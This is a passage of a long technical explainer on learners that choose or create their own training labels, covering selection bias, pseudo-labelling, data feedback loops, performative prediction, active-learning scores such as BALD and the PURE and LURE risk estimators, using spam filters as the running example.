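# Learning systems that choose or make their own training labels, and how this changes what they optimise

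## What a learner optimises when it also controls its labels

In supervised learning, a program learns from examples that each pair an input with a label, the right answer for that input. For a spam filter, the input is an email and the label is "spam" or "good". Training adjusts the program until its answers agree closely with the labels, in the hope that it will then do well on inputs that nobody has labelled. In the textbook setting, people collect the examples and label them, and the program influences neither step.

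Many working systems influence the labels they learn from. Some choose which inputs people label, some write the labels themselves, and some act in the world and learn only from the results of their actions. Training then minimises a somewhat different quantity from the one developers care about, and the system's scores on its own data can improve while its real performance stalls or falls.

### Target risk and the random sample

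Write x for an input and y for its correct label. A model is a function f_θ, where θ stands for the adjustable numbers (parameters) that training sets, and f_θ(x) is the model's answer to x. A loss function ℓ puts a price on each answer. In the simplest version the price is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The target risk is the average loss on the inputs the system will really meet, judged by correct labels:

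r(θ) = E[ℓ(f_θ(x), y)]

E is the expected value, here the average over the whole population of inputs and their labels. With the 0-or-1 loss, r is the error rate.

Nobody can compute r, because that would require the correct label of every message the filter will ever process. Ordinary training instead minimises the empirical risk, the average loss on a finite labelled sample, which developers can compute. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes r as a population quantity and the empirical risk as a sample quantity. Random sampling justifies this substitution because, when every message has the same chance of being drawn, easy and hard messages appear in their true proportions, apart from luck. A filter that errs on 3% of all mail will err on about 30 of 1,000 randomly drawn messages, give or take five or so. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal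 and Rainforth, 2021) adds that the sample must also be independent of θ. Training breaks that condition by fitting θ to the sample, which is why developers test a model on examples they held back.

Microsoft's Hotmail service once collected labels for a roughly random sample of incoming mail. *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (Chang, Yih and McCann, 2008) describes how the service polled over 200,000 volunteers daily, asking them to label randomly chosen messages sent to them, whether those messages were headed for the inbox, the junk folder or deletion. The sample was not truly random, because each user got at most one request a day and mail from known spammers on block lists was excluded, but internal studies found it a reasonable approximation. Recipients of the same newsletter disagreed about whether it was spam. Chang and colleagues calculated that even an optimal filter would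 misclassify about 1.5% of messages if it had to give every recipient of a mailing the same verdict, so better data could not reduce such a filter's target risk to zero.

Reinforcement learning uses rewards in place of the labels used in supervised learning. A policy, meaning a model seen as a rule for choosing outputs or actions, takes an action and receives a number that scores the result. Training then shifts the policy towards actions that earn more reward. A reward carries less information than a label. The label "spam" identifies the right answer and so scores every possible answer, while a reward scores only the action the policy took. A spam filter trained on rewards might learn that junking a certain message led to a complaint, but if it junks a message and nobody complains, it gets no evidence of what would have happened if it had delivered that message. Because the feedback depends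 on the action taken, a policy always helps determine its own training data.

### The objective that training in fact minimises

Two more symbols cover the departures from the textbook. Let s be 1 if an example enters training and 0 if it does not, and let ỹ be the label the example received, right or wrong. The training objective is then

J(θ) = E[s·ℓ(f_θ(x), ỹ)] / E[s]

Multiplying the loss by s, which is 1 for used examples and 0 for unused ones, removes the loss on every unused example. Dividing by E[s], the share of examples used, then gives the average loss over the used examples. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (2008) uses the same idea in different notation, where the observed distribution is the true distribution conditional on s = 1.

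If a coin toss decides s, and ỹ always equals y, then J equals r. Otherwise a little algebra splits the gap in two:

J(θ) − r(θ) = Cov(s, ℓ(f_θ(x), y)) / E[s] + E[s·(ℓ(f_θ(x), ỹ) − ℓ(f_θ(x), y))] / E[s]

The covariance (Cov) is positive when the selected examples are harder for the model than the average example, and negative when they are easier. The other term measures how much wrong labels distort the loss on the selected examples. If the gap between J and r is the same for every θ, it does no harm, because the same parameters minimise both. It can do harm when it varies with θ.

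When a learner selects its own training inputs, it can end up with a model that does worse on the full set of inputs, even if every label is correct. Suppose 900 of 1,000 messages are easy to classify and 100 are hard. Filter A misclassifies 1% of the easy messages and 30% of the hard ones, while filter B misclassifies 4% and 20%. Filter A is better overall, with an error rate of 3.9% against 5.6%. But suppose the selection rule, which decides which inputs enter training, picks all 100 hard messages and a random 100 of the easy ones. On this set A's error rate is 15.5% and B's is 12%, so training would select B. Developers can correct for this with importance weights, which multiply each example's contribution by roughly one over its probability of selection. Here each easy message would count nine times.

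### Three departures in a spam filter

The choice s may depend on the input. This happens by design in active learning, where the learner chooses the inputs for which it asks for labels. In the pool-based form it has a fixed stock of unlabelled inputs, the pool, and can compare them all before asking. In the stream-based form inputs arrive one after another and the learner must decide on the spot. Cacciarelli and Kulahci (2023), in *Active learning for data streams*, liken this to a manager who must accept or reject each job applicant before seeing the rest. (They also describe a variant in which the learner composes its own inputs, some of which turn out to be things no person can label.)

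A common example is a spam filter that requests labels only for messages it is unsure how to classify. Sculley (2007), in *Online Active Learning Methods for Fast Label-Efficient Spam Filtering*, tested several such rules on two public collections, of 92,189 and 37,822 messages. One rule requests a label with probability b/(b + |p|), where |p| measures how far the message lies from the boundary between spam and good mail, and b is a setting. This probability is lower for clear cases but never reaches zero. Another rule requests a label only when |p| falls below a fixed threshold. The selective rules matched random choice with as little as a tenth of the labels. But Sculley notes that under the fixed threshold, a filter that is confidently wrong gets no correction. This did not happen in the tests, because the filters tended to make mistakes with low confidence before making them with high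 confidence, but the same may not hold for other models or other mail. Farquhar and colleagues make the general point that with actively chosen data "we optimize the wrong objective", though they also find that the distortion can help neural networks trained on little data.

The label ỹ may be a pseudo-label, meaning one that the model produces and then trains on. A gold label comes from a trusted source outside the model, such as an expert or a reference answer. For example, a filter might file a message as spam and then train on it as an example of spam. The current filter makes no errors when measured against its own answers, so J is zero, its minimum, whatever r is. The objective therefore does not penalise the mistakes the filter already makes.

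The manual for *sa-learn*, the training tool of the open-source spam filter SpamAssassin, describes training the program's Bayesian classifier, which learns word statistics, on its own results. SpamAssassin's developers consider this safe only if the user retrains the classifier on any errors found, and they do not support it, citing experiments in which it worked badly. By default, SpamAssassin instead trains the classifier without user involvement, labelling a message as good if it scores below 0.1 and as spam if it scores above 12.0. This score leaves out the Bayesian rules, so the classifier does not determine its own labels. The labels are still machine-made, and mail that scores between the thresholds is not used for training, so s depends on the input here as well. The manual recommends adding some hand-labelled mail.

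Either s or ỹ may depend on the model's own actions. Gmail's filter relied heavily on users pressing "Report Spam" and "Not Spam", and three Google engineers, Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describe the problems this caused in *The War Against Spam*. Users label only the filter's mistakes, and many hardly ever open the spam folder, so a good message that the filter puts there will probably never get a label. Unreported messages in the inbox cause a different problem. Suppose a new kind of spam reaches 100 people and 30 report it. If training counts the other 70 copies as good mail, most of the labels for that spam are wrong. Taylor and colleagues used several sampling heuristics to limit such problems, but give no figures on how well they worked.

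An active learner can request a label for any message it receives, but a spam filter that relies on complaints gets no label for junked mail unless someone checks the junk folder. *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007) finds the same pattern in document retrieval and online advertising, where users cannot react to what they never saw. This missing feedback can severely impair simple learners that update only on their mistakes.

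Because correct labels are so scarce, developers watch a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the target risk. Common proxies are a model's confidence, the agreement among its answers, and user approval. For a spam filter, the natural proxy is the number of complaints. But a filter that sends more mail of every kind to the spam folder leaves less spam in the inbox and so draws fewer complaints, while users don't notice the good mail they lose. Taylor and colleagues come close to this mistake when they treat the fact that users rarely check the spam folder as a sign that the filter is precise. Two pages later, they give the same habit as a reason why false alarms go unreported. Only an audit sample, made up of randomly drawn inputs that have gold labels and are kept out of training, would show whether the filter is precise or its false alarms are going unreported.

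### The labelling loop

In a deployed system, these choices recur. The filter sorts users' mail, and the operator collects messages and clicks. A selection rule picks some of the messages, and people or the filter itself label them. The operator then retrains the filter on the enlarged data and redeploys it. The new version learns any errors the previous one left in the data as if they were correct, and it sorts the mail that supplies the next round of examples.

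*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) models the loop as an algorithm. Each round adds m new examples with human labels and k with labels from the latest model, then trains a new model on all the data gathered so far. In the paper's example, two thirds of the women pictured in hospitals are nurses and one third are doctors, but nothing in the pictures shows which. The classifier with the lowest error rate labels them all nurses and is wrong a third of the time. Once its labels join the data, the share of nurses rises. A model that labelled a random two thirds "nurse" and the rest "doctor" would be wrong more often, four times in nine, but would leave the proportions unchanged. Choosing the model with the lowest error in a single round can therefore distort the data more over repeated rounds.

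They also proved a limit on the damage. Suppose each model exaggerates a bias in its training data by at most δ, and that more data never makes this worse. If each new batch has m human labels and k model labels, the total distortion can never exceed δ·(m + k)/m. To see where this formula comes from, suppose the distortion in the data has settled at d. The model's labels then carry a distortion of d + δ and make up k/(m + k) of each new batch. For d to hold steady, it must equal (d + δ)·k/(m + k), which gives d = δk/m. Adding the model's own δ brings the total to δ(m + k)/m. The limit is 2δ when half the new labels come from the model and 5δ when 80% do, and there is no limit when there are no human labels.

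The size of this effect in practice varied a great deal across their experiments. On small images, half of which showed dogs, 90 rounds raised the share of "dog" answers by 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Accuracy rose over the same rounds because the training set had grown tenfold. The distortion was larger on photographs of everyday activities. In the categories Taori and Hashimoto tracked, about 70% of the people were labelled "female". The first model raised that share to 90%, and after 16 rounds it was 97% when the model supplied most of the new labels and 95% when it supplied half. Most of the distortion was therefore present before any feedback, which then added to it and kept it in the data.

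The results for GPT-2, a small language model, depended on how it produced text. The average number of quotation marks per text, a rough sign of repetitive writing, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 in 13 rounds when the model sampled words at random in proportion to their probability (leaving out the least likely). When it searched for the most probable text, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, beyond the predicted limit. Deliberate overtraining lowered the final figure to 0.8, but perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, rose from 32 to 599. Adding real data looks like the better remedy. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) cites work in which fresh or accumulated real data stabilised such loops, as the m in the formula would suggest.

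### Self-made drift and change in the outside world

Mail also changes for reasons unrelated to labelling. Taylor and colleagues note that the source and content of phishing messages can change by the hour during a campaign. Researchers call such a change in the data over time concept drift. It changes r, because the filter will meet different inputs, whereas the labelling loop can move J away from r while r stays the same. Taori and Hashimoto kept the inputs and the human labelling fixed throughout, so the growing bias in their data could only have come from the model's labels.

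A change in the world and a fault in the labels can be hard to tell apart while a system is running. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020), which introduced the study of predictions that alter what they predict, notes that this effect can look like ordinary distribution shift, which is usually handled by frequent retraining. Retraining is sensible when the world has changed and the new labels are sound. If the labels are the problem, each retraining repeats the feedback loop. One way to find out is to keep an old copy of the mail filter frozen and score it alongside the retrained one on a random sample of new mail with gold labels. If the frozen copy gets worse, the mail has changed. If it holds steady while the retrained copy gets worse, the retraining is at fault.

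Some cases belong to both kinds. Spammers rewrite their messages to get past the filter, so the filter changes the mail itself. The effects can also differ between the people a developer observes and everyone else. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) work out a worst case in which people's reactions make the predictions wrong in the population but right in the sample. The model would then pass a check on existing users but fail on new ones.

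A retraining loop can settle on a model that is not the best one available. A performatively stable model is the best one for the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) contrasts this with the performatively optimal model, which has the lowest risk once its own effects are counted, and notes that a stable model's risk is never lower than that and may be higher. For example, a spam filter that sends every genuine email from one bank to the junk folder can stay the same through each retraining, because nobody looks in the folder and corrects the mistakes.

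## Classifiers that ask for labels on hard examples

In active learning, people still supply the labels, so every label can be correct, and any harm has to come from the choice of inputs. Researchers take that risk because choosing well can save a lot of labelling. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* gives a simple example in which the inputs are numbers on a line and every number above some unknown threshold is positive. A learner that requests labels for random numbers needs about a million of them to reach an error rate of one in a million. A learner that chooses its inputs needs about 20, because it can ask about the middle number, then about the middle of whichever half must contain the threshold, and so on.

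Few real problems can be searched this cleanly, because inputs differ in many ways at once and no simple rule separates the classes perfectly. Practical methods still ask for labels where the answer is in doubt, by scoring each input in the pool and requesting labels for those that score highest.

### Uncertainty sampling, query by committee and BALD

Uncertainty sampling, which David Lewis and William Gale described for text classifiers in 1994, is the simplest of these methods. A person labels a few randomly picked inputs, and the learner trains a classifier on them. The classifier then estimates a probability for every input left in the pool. The learner requests the label of the input whose probability lies nearest to 50%, adds it to the training set, retrains and starts again. Some classifiers draw a boundary instead of estimating probabilities, and for those the learner picks the input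 nearest the boundary. With more than two classes, a common score is the entropy of the prediction:

H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

Here p_k is the estimated probability of class k. The entropy is 0 bits when one class has probability 1, 0.47 bits for a 90/10 split between two classes, and 1 bit for an even split between two classes.

A classifier can be confident and wrong, and uncertainty sampling then skips the inputs that would correct it. Query by committee uses several classifiers that all fit the labels collected so far but disagree on other inputs, for instance because they were trained from different random starting points. Each classifier predicts a label for every input in the pool, and the learner requests the true label for the input on which the predictions are most evenly split. A label that confirms a unanimous prediction would rule out none of the classifiers.

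Houlsby and colleagues proposed a Bayesian version in 2011, called Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD). A Bayesian model does not settle on one set of parameters θ. It keeps a probability distribution over all of them, the posterior, which gives more weight to those that explain the labelled data D well. The posterior thus acts as a very large committee, and the score for an input x is

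BALD(x) = H[y | x, D] − E_θ[H[y | x, θ]]

To compute it, the learner draws many values of θ from the posterior and gets a prediction from each. The first term is the entropy of the average prediction. For the second term, the learner takes the entropy of each prediction and averages the results. Subtracting the second term from the first gives the information, in bits, that the label is expected to provide about θ.

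Two emails show why the second term matters. Every plausible filter gives the first email a 50% chance of being spam, perhaps because half the recipients want it and half don't. For the second, half the plausible filters give 99% and half give 1%. The average prediction is 50% for both, so uncertainty sampling ranks them equally. BALD gives the first email 1 − 1 = 0 bits, because its label would not favour any filter over another. It gives the second 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 bits, because its label would rule out about half the filters.

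Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a neural network of useful size, so researchers approximate it. One popular method, Monte Carlo dropout, switches off random parts of the network and treats each resulting prediction as one committee member's vote.

BALD scores an input by how much its label would reveal about the model's parameters, regardless of how often similar inputs occur. In *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues point out that BALD therefore tends to favour inputs with little relevance to the predictions the model will have to make. They propose measuring the information gained about those predictions instead.

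Scores of this kind can also favour inputs that are merely confusing. In *A Lagrangian Duality Approach to Active Learning*, Elenter, NaderiAlizadeh and Ribeiro (2022) devised another measure of informativeness and altered images of handwritten digits step by step to raise their scores. One "1" became a blur of a 7, a 2 and a 1. The researchers conclude that informative examples may be hard to tell from outliers such as mislabelled images.

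### A learner that never asks about its mistake

Dasgupta uses a data set of four groups on a line to show that choosing hard inputs can leave a learner permanently worse off. Dasgupta and Hsu had already published the example, with the same numbers, in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (2008). The letters are added here.

| Group, from left to right | Share of the data | Correct label |
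|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | minus |
| B | 5% | plus |
| C | 5% | minus in the left half, plus in the right half |
| D | 45% | plus |

The learner may only choose a threshold, labelling everything below it minus and everything else plus. The best threshold lies between A and B and mislabels only the left half of C, which is 2.5% of the data. A threshold in the middle of C labels all of C correctly but mislabels all of B, for an error rate of 5%.

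Suppose the learner starts with ten random labels. The chance that all ten come from the large groups A and D is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. In that case, the learner places its threshold roughly halfway between A and D, which is inside C, and queries the nearest unlabelled point, which is also in C. Each answer moves the threshold a little, but every later query also lands in C. The threshold settles in the middle of C, with an error rate of 5%, and further queries do not shift it. The learner never queries B because B lies well to the left of the threshold, where it predicts minus with high confidence.

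The learner could not tell from its own labelled data that a better threshold exists, because its final threshold classifies every labelled example correctly. The better threshold would misclassify every queried point from the left half of C. Training therefore favours the worse threshold, and more queries in C only strengthen this bias. Dasgupta expects the problem to be worse in high dimensions, where a group like B is easier to miss.

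Inheriting an unrepresentative set of labelled data can cause the same failure as bad luck in the first ten labels. *Semi-supervised Active Regression* (Devvrit, Rajaraman and Awasthi, 2021) considers a learner that starts with such a set. The initial boundary can then be so far from the right place that the points on both sides of it have the same label. Asking about those points doesn't show the learner which way to move the boundary, so uncertainty sampling never reaches the best classifier.

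One remedy is to judge confidence by all the classifiers that fit the labels so far. An algorithm by Cohn, Atlas and Ladner requests an example's label whenever any two of these classifiers disagree about it. In the four-group example, every threshold between A and D fits the labels from those two groups. Some of these thresholds classify B as plus and others as minus, so the learner will request a label from B.

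That algorithm assumes that some classifier makes no errors. Dasgupta describes a successor, called DHM after its authors, for the usual case in which every classifier makes some errors. It keeps every classifier whose error is close to the lowest found so far. It requests a label when the remaining classifiers disagree about an input, and otherwise fills in the answer they agree on. A filled-in label may be wrong, but all the remaining classifiers give that same answer, so the mistake changes their measured errors by the same amount and doesn't affect their ranking.

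The savings shrink when the classes overlap. If the best available classifier has an error rate of ν and the learner may exceed it by ε, labelling randomly chosen examples takes on the order of ν/ε² labels and active learning takes at least on the order of ν²/ε² in the worst case, each multiplied by the same measure of the model's complexity. With ν at 5% and ε at 1%, those figures are 500 and 25. With ν at 30%, they are 3,000 and 900, a much smaller advantage. Keeping track of all plausible classifiers is also hard for anything as flexible as a neural network, even though DHM does so indirectly.

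Dasgupta and Hsu's own remedy in 2008 was to choose groups of inputs and then sample at random within each group. Their algorithm first arranges the pool into a tree of clusters without using any labels. It queries random members of a cluster, splits the cluster if their labels are mixed, and makes fewer queries in clusters that look pure. When it reaches its query limit, it gives every input the majority label of its cluster. Random sampling keeps the estimate for each cluster unbiased, and the algorithm can't get stuck querying near one decision boundary because it doesn't use a boundary to choose queries.

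Dasgupta and Hsu's rule can still send queries where labels are less useful. They describe two clusters of equal size, one with 5% minority labels and one with 50%. The rule sends ten times as many queries to the evenly mixed cluster. Random sampling does better if no further split can improve that cluster but splitting the other would remove all its errors. They argue that the loss is limited because such cases arise only when even the best clustering leaves many errors.

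### When the choice of inputs changes the best model

Active learning changes how often each input appears in training but leaves the relation between inputs and labels alone, because the learner picks an input before it sees the label. Let L_θ(x) be the average loss of model θ on input x, and q(x) the share of the training data that selection gives to x. With many labels, training minimises

J(θ) = Σ q(x)·L_θ(x)

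Suppose that one setting of the parameters, θ*, has the lowest achievable loss on every input. Then θ* minimises each term of the sum, so it also minimises the sum for any positive shares q(x). Selection can slow or speed up learning, but the best model stays the same.

If no such setting exists, the model has to accept errors on some inputs to avoid errors on others, and q determines which errors count for more. The four groups show this even when the learner requests labels from B. The threshold in the middle of C misclassifies all of B, and the better threshold misclassifies half of C. If the selection rule takes three times as many points from C as from B, half of C outweighs all of B by 1.5 to 1, and training picks the worse threshold. A richer model that could switch from minus to plus, back to minus and to plus again would classify all four groups correctly, and the proportions would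 not affect the result, though it would still need some labels from B.

Elenter and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a different formulation. They require the loss on each input to stay below a limit, whereas ordinary training only minimises the average loss. If a model can meet all the limits, and the same inputs can occur in the selected data and the full data, then training on either imposes the same requirements, regardless of how often each input occurs. However, this result describes a learner with unlimited labels. With a few hundred labels, a flexible model can fit every labelled point and still be wrong almost anywhere between them.

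David MacKay raised the question of bias in 1992, in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, and Farquhar and colleagues report that he dismissed it on Bayesian grounds. The argument rests on how a Bayesian learner updates its beliefs. After n labels, the posterior is

p(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) · p(y₁ | x₁, θ) · … · p(y_n | x_n, θ)

The full probability of the data also includes, for each step, the probability that the selection rule picks that input given the earlier data. Given those earlier data, this factor is the same for every θ, so it cancels. A Bayesian who has the inputs and their labels therefore does not need to know why the learner asked about those inputs. This applies the likelihood principle, which holds that data affect inferences about θ only through the probability that each θ gives them.

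Farquhar and colleagues reply that the principle is controversial, and that using it here assumes a well-specified model, meaning that some value of θ describes the true relation between inputs and labels. MacKay also acknowledges in his abstract that his selection criteria all assume that the set of candidate models is correct, which he says "may prove to be their main weakness".

The assumption fails for the threshold learner. If that learner has a Bayesian prior over thresholds, allows for a small rate of random label errors, and keeps asking about C, its posterior will concentrate on the middle of C. It will become more and more certain of a threshold that is twice as bad as the best one. The algebra is correct, but it shows only that the selection rule does not distort a comparison between the candidates on the selected inputs. If every candidate is wrong somewhere, the one that wins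 this comparison may not have the lowest target risk.

### Querying by lottery and weighting the answers

Alina Beygelzimer, Sanjoy Dasgupta and John Langford introduced importance-weighted active learning in 2009 to remove the bias without assuming a correct model. As each input arrives in a stream, the learner uses what it has seen so far to compute a probability p, which is high if the label looks useful and low otherwise. It requests the label with probability p and, if it gets the label, stores the example with weight 1/p. The learner trains on the weighted sum of losses.

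The correction takes one line to check. An input with loss ℓ contributes ℓ/p with probability p and nothing otherwise, so its expected contribution is

p·(ℓ/p) + (1 − p)·0 = ℓ

This is what the input would have contributed if the learner had labelled everything. The result holds for every model θ and any rule that keeps p above zero. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) notes that other corrections for biased samples have to estimate the bias, whereas here the learner knows every selection probability exactly because it set them itself. Sculley's spam filter could use such weights under the rule that gives every message some chance of a label, but not under the fixed threshold.

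Weighting each labelled example by 1/p, where p is the probability of requesting its label, increases the variance of the estimated loss. Suppose a filter is confident about a message and sets p at 0.01. If the filter is wrong, with a loss of 1, the message contributes nothing 99 times in 100 and contributes 100 the other time. The average is correctly 1, but the standard deviation is about 10, so one unlikely draw can pull the model towards a single example. A higher minimum for p limits such jumps but uses more labels on easy inputs.

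Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Active Learning under Label Shift*, met the same difficulty in a related problem, where class proportions differ between the data available for labelling and the data seen in use. Their example is a bird classifier for New York built from Google images. Weights alone could correct the proportions, but large differences need large weights. They therefore first used the classifier's predicted classes to draw a more balanced sample, then applied weights only to the remaining difference. Wrong predictions put some bias back in, but in image classification tests the combination reduced the number of labels that popular active learning methods needed by up to 60%.

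### PURE and LURE

A pool is harder to handle than a stream. The learner does not usually label the same input twice, so each draw removes an input from the pool and changes the chances of the rest. Farquhar and colleagues worked out weights for this case in 2021. Let N be the size of the pool, M the number of labels, ℓ_m the loss on the m-th input drawn, and q_m the probability that this input had of being next. Nearly all active learning research at the time used the naive estimator, which simply averages the losses:

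R̃ = (ℓ₁ + … + ℓ_M) / M

One draw from a pool of four inputs is enough to show the bias. Three inputs are easy for the model, with a loss of 0.1 each, and one is hard, with a loss of 0.9. The true mean is 0.3. The selection rule favours the hard input and picks it with probability 1/2, and picks each easy one with probability 1/6. The expected value of the naive estimate is

3 × (1/6 × 0.1) + 1/2 × 0.9 = 0.5

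The weight for a single draw is 1/(Nq), the ratio of the input's probability under uniform random choice, 1/N, to its actual selection probability, q. Each easy input has a weight of 1.5 and the hard one has a weight of 0.5, so the weighted loss is 0.15 if the draw is easy and 0.45 if it is hard. Each outcome has probability 1/2, so the expected weighted loss is 0.3, which equals the true mean.

In this example the weights also reduce the variance. The naive estimate is either 0.1 or 0.9, while the weighted one is either 0.15 or 0.45. The weighted estimate varies less because the hard input's small weight partly offsets its large loss. If the selection probabilities were exactly proportional to the losses (3/4 for the hard input and 1/12 for each easy one), every draw would give 0.3. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Nobody can choose such probabilities in practice,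 because nobody knows the losses before seeing the labels, but a selection rule that roughly predicts which inputs have high losses gets part of the benefit.

After the first draw the simple weight no longer works. The input already drawn cannot come up again, so the weighted loss of the second draw estimates only what the remaining inputs contribute. The Plain Unbiased Risk Estimator (PURE) adds the missing part, which the learner already knows:

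a_m = ℓ_m / (N·q_m) + (ℓ₁ + … + ℓ_{m−1}) / N

R̃_PURE = (a₁ + … + a_M) / M

If the first draw was the hard input, three easy ones remain, each with probability 1/3 of being drawn next. The next weight is therefore 1/(4 × 1/3) = 0.75, and the weighted loss is 0.075. Adding 0.9/4 = 0.225 for the hard input gives 0.3 again.

Each a_m is an unbiased estimate, but PURE gives early draws more weight than late ones, even when the learner picks at random and no correction is necessary. With 50 random labels from a pool of 100, the first gets a weight of 1.49 and the last 0.51. The Levelled Unbiased Risk Estimator (LURE) combines the same a_m in different proportions to remove this imbalance. In its final form it is a weighted average of the losses:

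R̃_LURE = (v₁ℓ₁ + … + v_Mℓ_M) / M

v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · [1/((N − m + 1)·q_m) − 1]

Just before draw m, N − m + 1 inputs remain, so random choice would give each a probability of 1/(N − m + 1). If q_m equals that, the square bracket is zero and the weight is 1. If the selection rule favoured the input, the bracket is negative and the weight falls below 1. The factor in front of the bracket shrinks the correction as the learner labels more of the pool. Once it has labelled everything, all the weights are 1 and LURE is the ordinary average. For a single draw, v₁ reduces to 1/(Nq).

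With two draws from the same four inputs, and the remaining inputs keeping their relative chances after the first draw, the estimators give these results:

| Order of draws | Probability | Naive | PURE | LURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, then easy | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.350 |
| Easy, then hard | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.275 | 0.317 |
| Easy, then easy | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| Expected value | | 0.42 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

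The naive estimate is closer to the truth than with one draw, because two labels cover half the pool. PURE and LURE are both right on average, but LURE varies less, with a standard deviation of 0.076 against PURE's 0.087.

Both estimators require that every unlabelled input could be selected at every draw. If the rule in the one-draw example never picked the hard input, no weight could correct for its absence, and the expected estimate would be 0.075, a quarter of the true mean. The learner in Dasgupta's example has the same problem because it always picks the point nearest its threshold. It has no chance of picking a point from B, and weighting the points from A, C and D cannot reveal the errors in B.

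Farquhar and colleagues suggest two ways to adapt a rule that always takes the top-scoring input. The learner can turn the scores into probabilities, so that inputs with higher scores are more likely to be picked but none is certain to be. Or it can pick at random in, say, 10% of draws and follow the rule in the rest. At 10%, group B would get about one query in 200, and each of those labels would carry a weight of about ten. The learner would eventually find its mistake, after requesting many labels for C.

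### Why the correction did not help neural networks

Farquhar and colleagues tried the weights on a simple model and a flexible one. The simple model was linear regression, which fits a straight line, and they trained it on artificial data that follow a curve. Selection over-represented unusual points, which tilted the unweighted line towards them. After only a few labels, the weighted line was close to the one that labels for the whole pool would have given. A straight line cannot fit every point of a curve, so the proportions of different points in the training data should matter for this model.

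The flexible model was a Bayesian neural network with about 80,000 parameters, trained to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. Farquhar and colleagues had made the classes unequal in size and mislabelled some images, which should have made the selection bias more damaging. Using the weights to estimate the risk of a fixed network removed the bias and reduced the variance, but using them in training made the network's test loss and accuracy slightly worse. Training with the weights similarly made little difference or did slight harm when they used pictures of clothing, equal proportions of each digit, or Monte Carlo dropout.

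Their explanation is that two biases partly cancelled. Selection picks hard inputs, which makes the average training loss higher than the target risk. Overfitting, in which a model adapts to quirks of its training examples, makes the training loss lower than the target risk. For linear regression, the overfitting bias was small, so removing the selection bias clearly helped. For the network on MNIST, the two biases were similar in size and opposite in sign, so removing the selection bias left the overfitting bias uncorrected. On the clothing images, the overfitting bias was much larger, so correcting for selection could achieve little. On this account, choosing hard examples acts as a crude form of regularisation, meaning a measure that limits overfitting.

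If this account is right, a network that overfits little should benefit from the weights. Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*. A depth uncertainty network treats its number of layers as unknown, favouring a shallow, simple network while labels are few and deeper ones as they accumulate. They ran it on nine standard regression data sets, 40 times each, mostly with 20 new labels per round. They confirmed that LURE removed the selection bias and that the network overfitted less than one with Monte Carlo dropout. On at least some of the data sets, they judged the selection bias to be larger than the bias from overfitting (one sentence in their results reverses the comparison, apparently by mistake). Training with the weights should therefore have improved the predictions, but it made practically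 no difference.

Murray and colleagues also dispute the reasoning. A model's expected squared error can be split into bias squared and variance, where variance is how much the trained model changes from one training set to another. They argue that overfitting is part of variance, which always adds to the error, so it cannot cancel a bias. They suggest that the weights did remove a bias, but that unequal weights added enough variance to offset the benefit. Linear regression avoided this problem because a few points are enough to determine a straight line, whatever their weights. They add that the linear regression experiment used a selection rule much closer to always taking the top-scoring point, which makes it harder to meet the requirement that every point have a real chance of being selected.

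These experiments do not settle either explanation. Murray and colleagues offer the variance account as a hypothesis and did not measure the variance of their trained networks. The lower variance that Farquhar and colleagues found on MNIST does not refute it, because they measured how much the risk estimate varied for a fixed network. The cancellation account is also incomplete, because two biases can offset each other in size at one trained network without showing which training objective would have led to a better network. A constant difference between the training objective and the target risk, for example, leaves the best parameters unchanged.

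A simpler possible explanation is that the network can fit all its labelled examples almost perfectly. Every loss is then near zero, so multiplying the losses by different weights hardly changes the solution. This would explain why the weights made no difference in the later tests, but not why they did slight harm on MNIST. Farquhar and colleagues cite 2019 work by Byrd and Lipton that questioned the value of importance weights in deep learning generally.

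Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, still treated the cancellation explanation as a hypothesis. The Cambridge group's companion paper, *Depth Uncertainty Networks for Active Learning* (2021), used LURE only to measure overfitting, not to improve training. The case for using LURE is stronger in testing, where the model is fixed and overfitting to the test labels is not an issue.

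The evidence supports using the weights in training when the model is too simple to fit the data and every input has a reasonable chance of selection. There is little evidence for using them with neural networks, and few researchers did. When Farquhar and colleagues looked at 15 widely cited papers on active learning for images, two mentioned the bias and none corrected it. A network that gains nothing from weights can still miss a group like B, and the only way to fix this is to label some of that group, either at random or by a rule that spreads labels across the pool.

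## Selection scores tested against random choice: pool coverage and preference uncertainty

A rule that spreads labels across the pool aims for good pool coverage, meaning that every input in the pool is close to a labelled one. It does not use the classifier's uncertainty, so in the four-group example, if each group is compact, it reaches group B within a few labels even when the classifier is confident about that group. Pool coverage is still a proxy for model quality, and a selection rule is worth using only if it produces a better model than the same number of randomly chosen labels would.

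### Core-set selection

Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, turned to coverage because uncertainty scores had done badly in their tests on image classifiers. One extra label barely changes a neural network, and retraining is slow, so the learner has to request labels in large batches. The top-scoring images in a batch tend to resemble each other. Random choice even beat a rule that computed each image's true loss from its hidden label and sampled in proportion to that loss. Such sampling probabilities would be ideal for estimating risk with importance weights, but they produced a poor training set when used without them.

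Their alternative, core-set selection, picks a set of images s that minimises the covering radius:

δ(s) = max_i min_{j in s} Δ(x_i, x_j)

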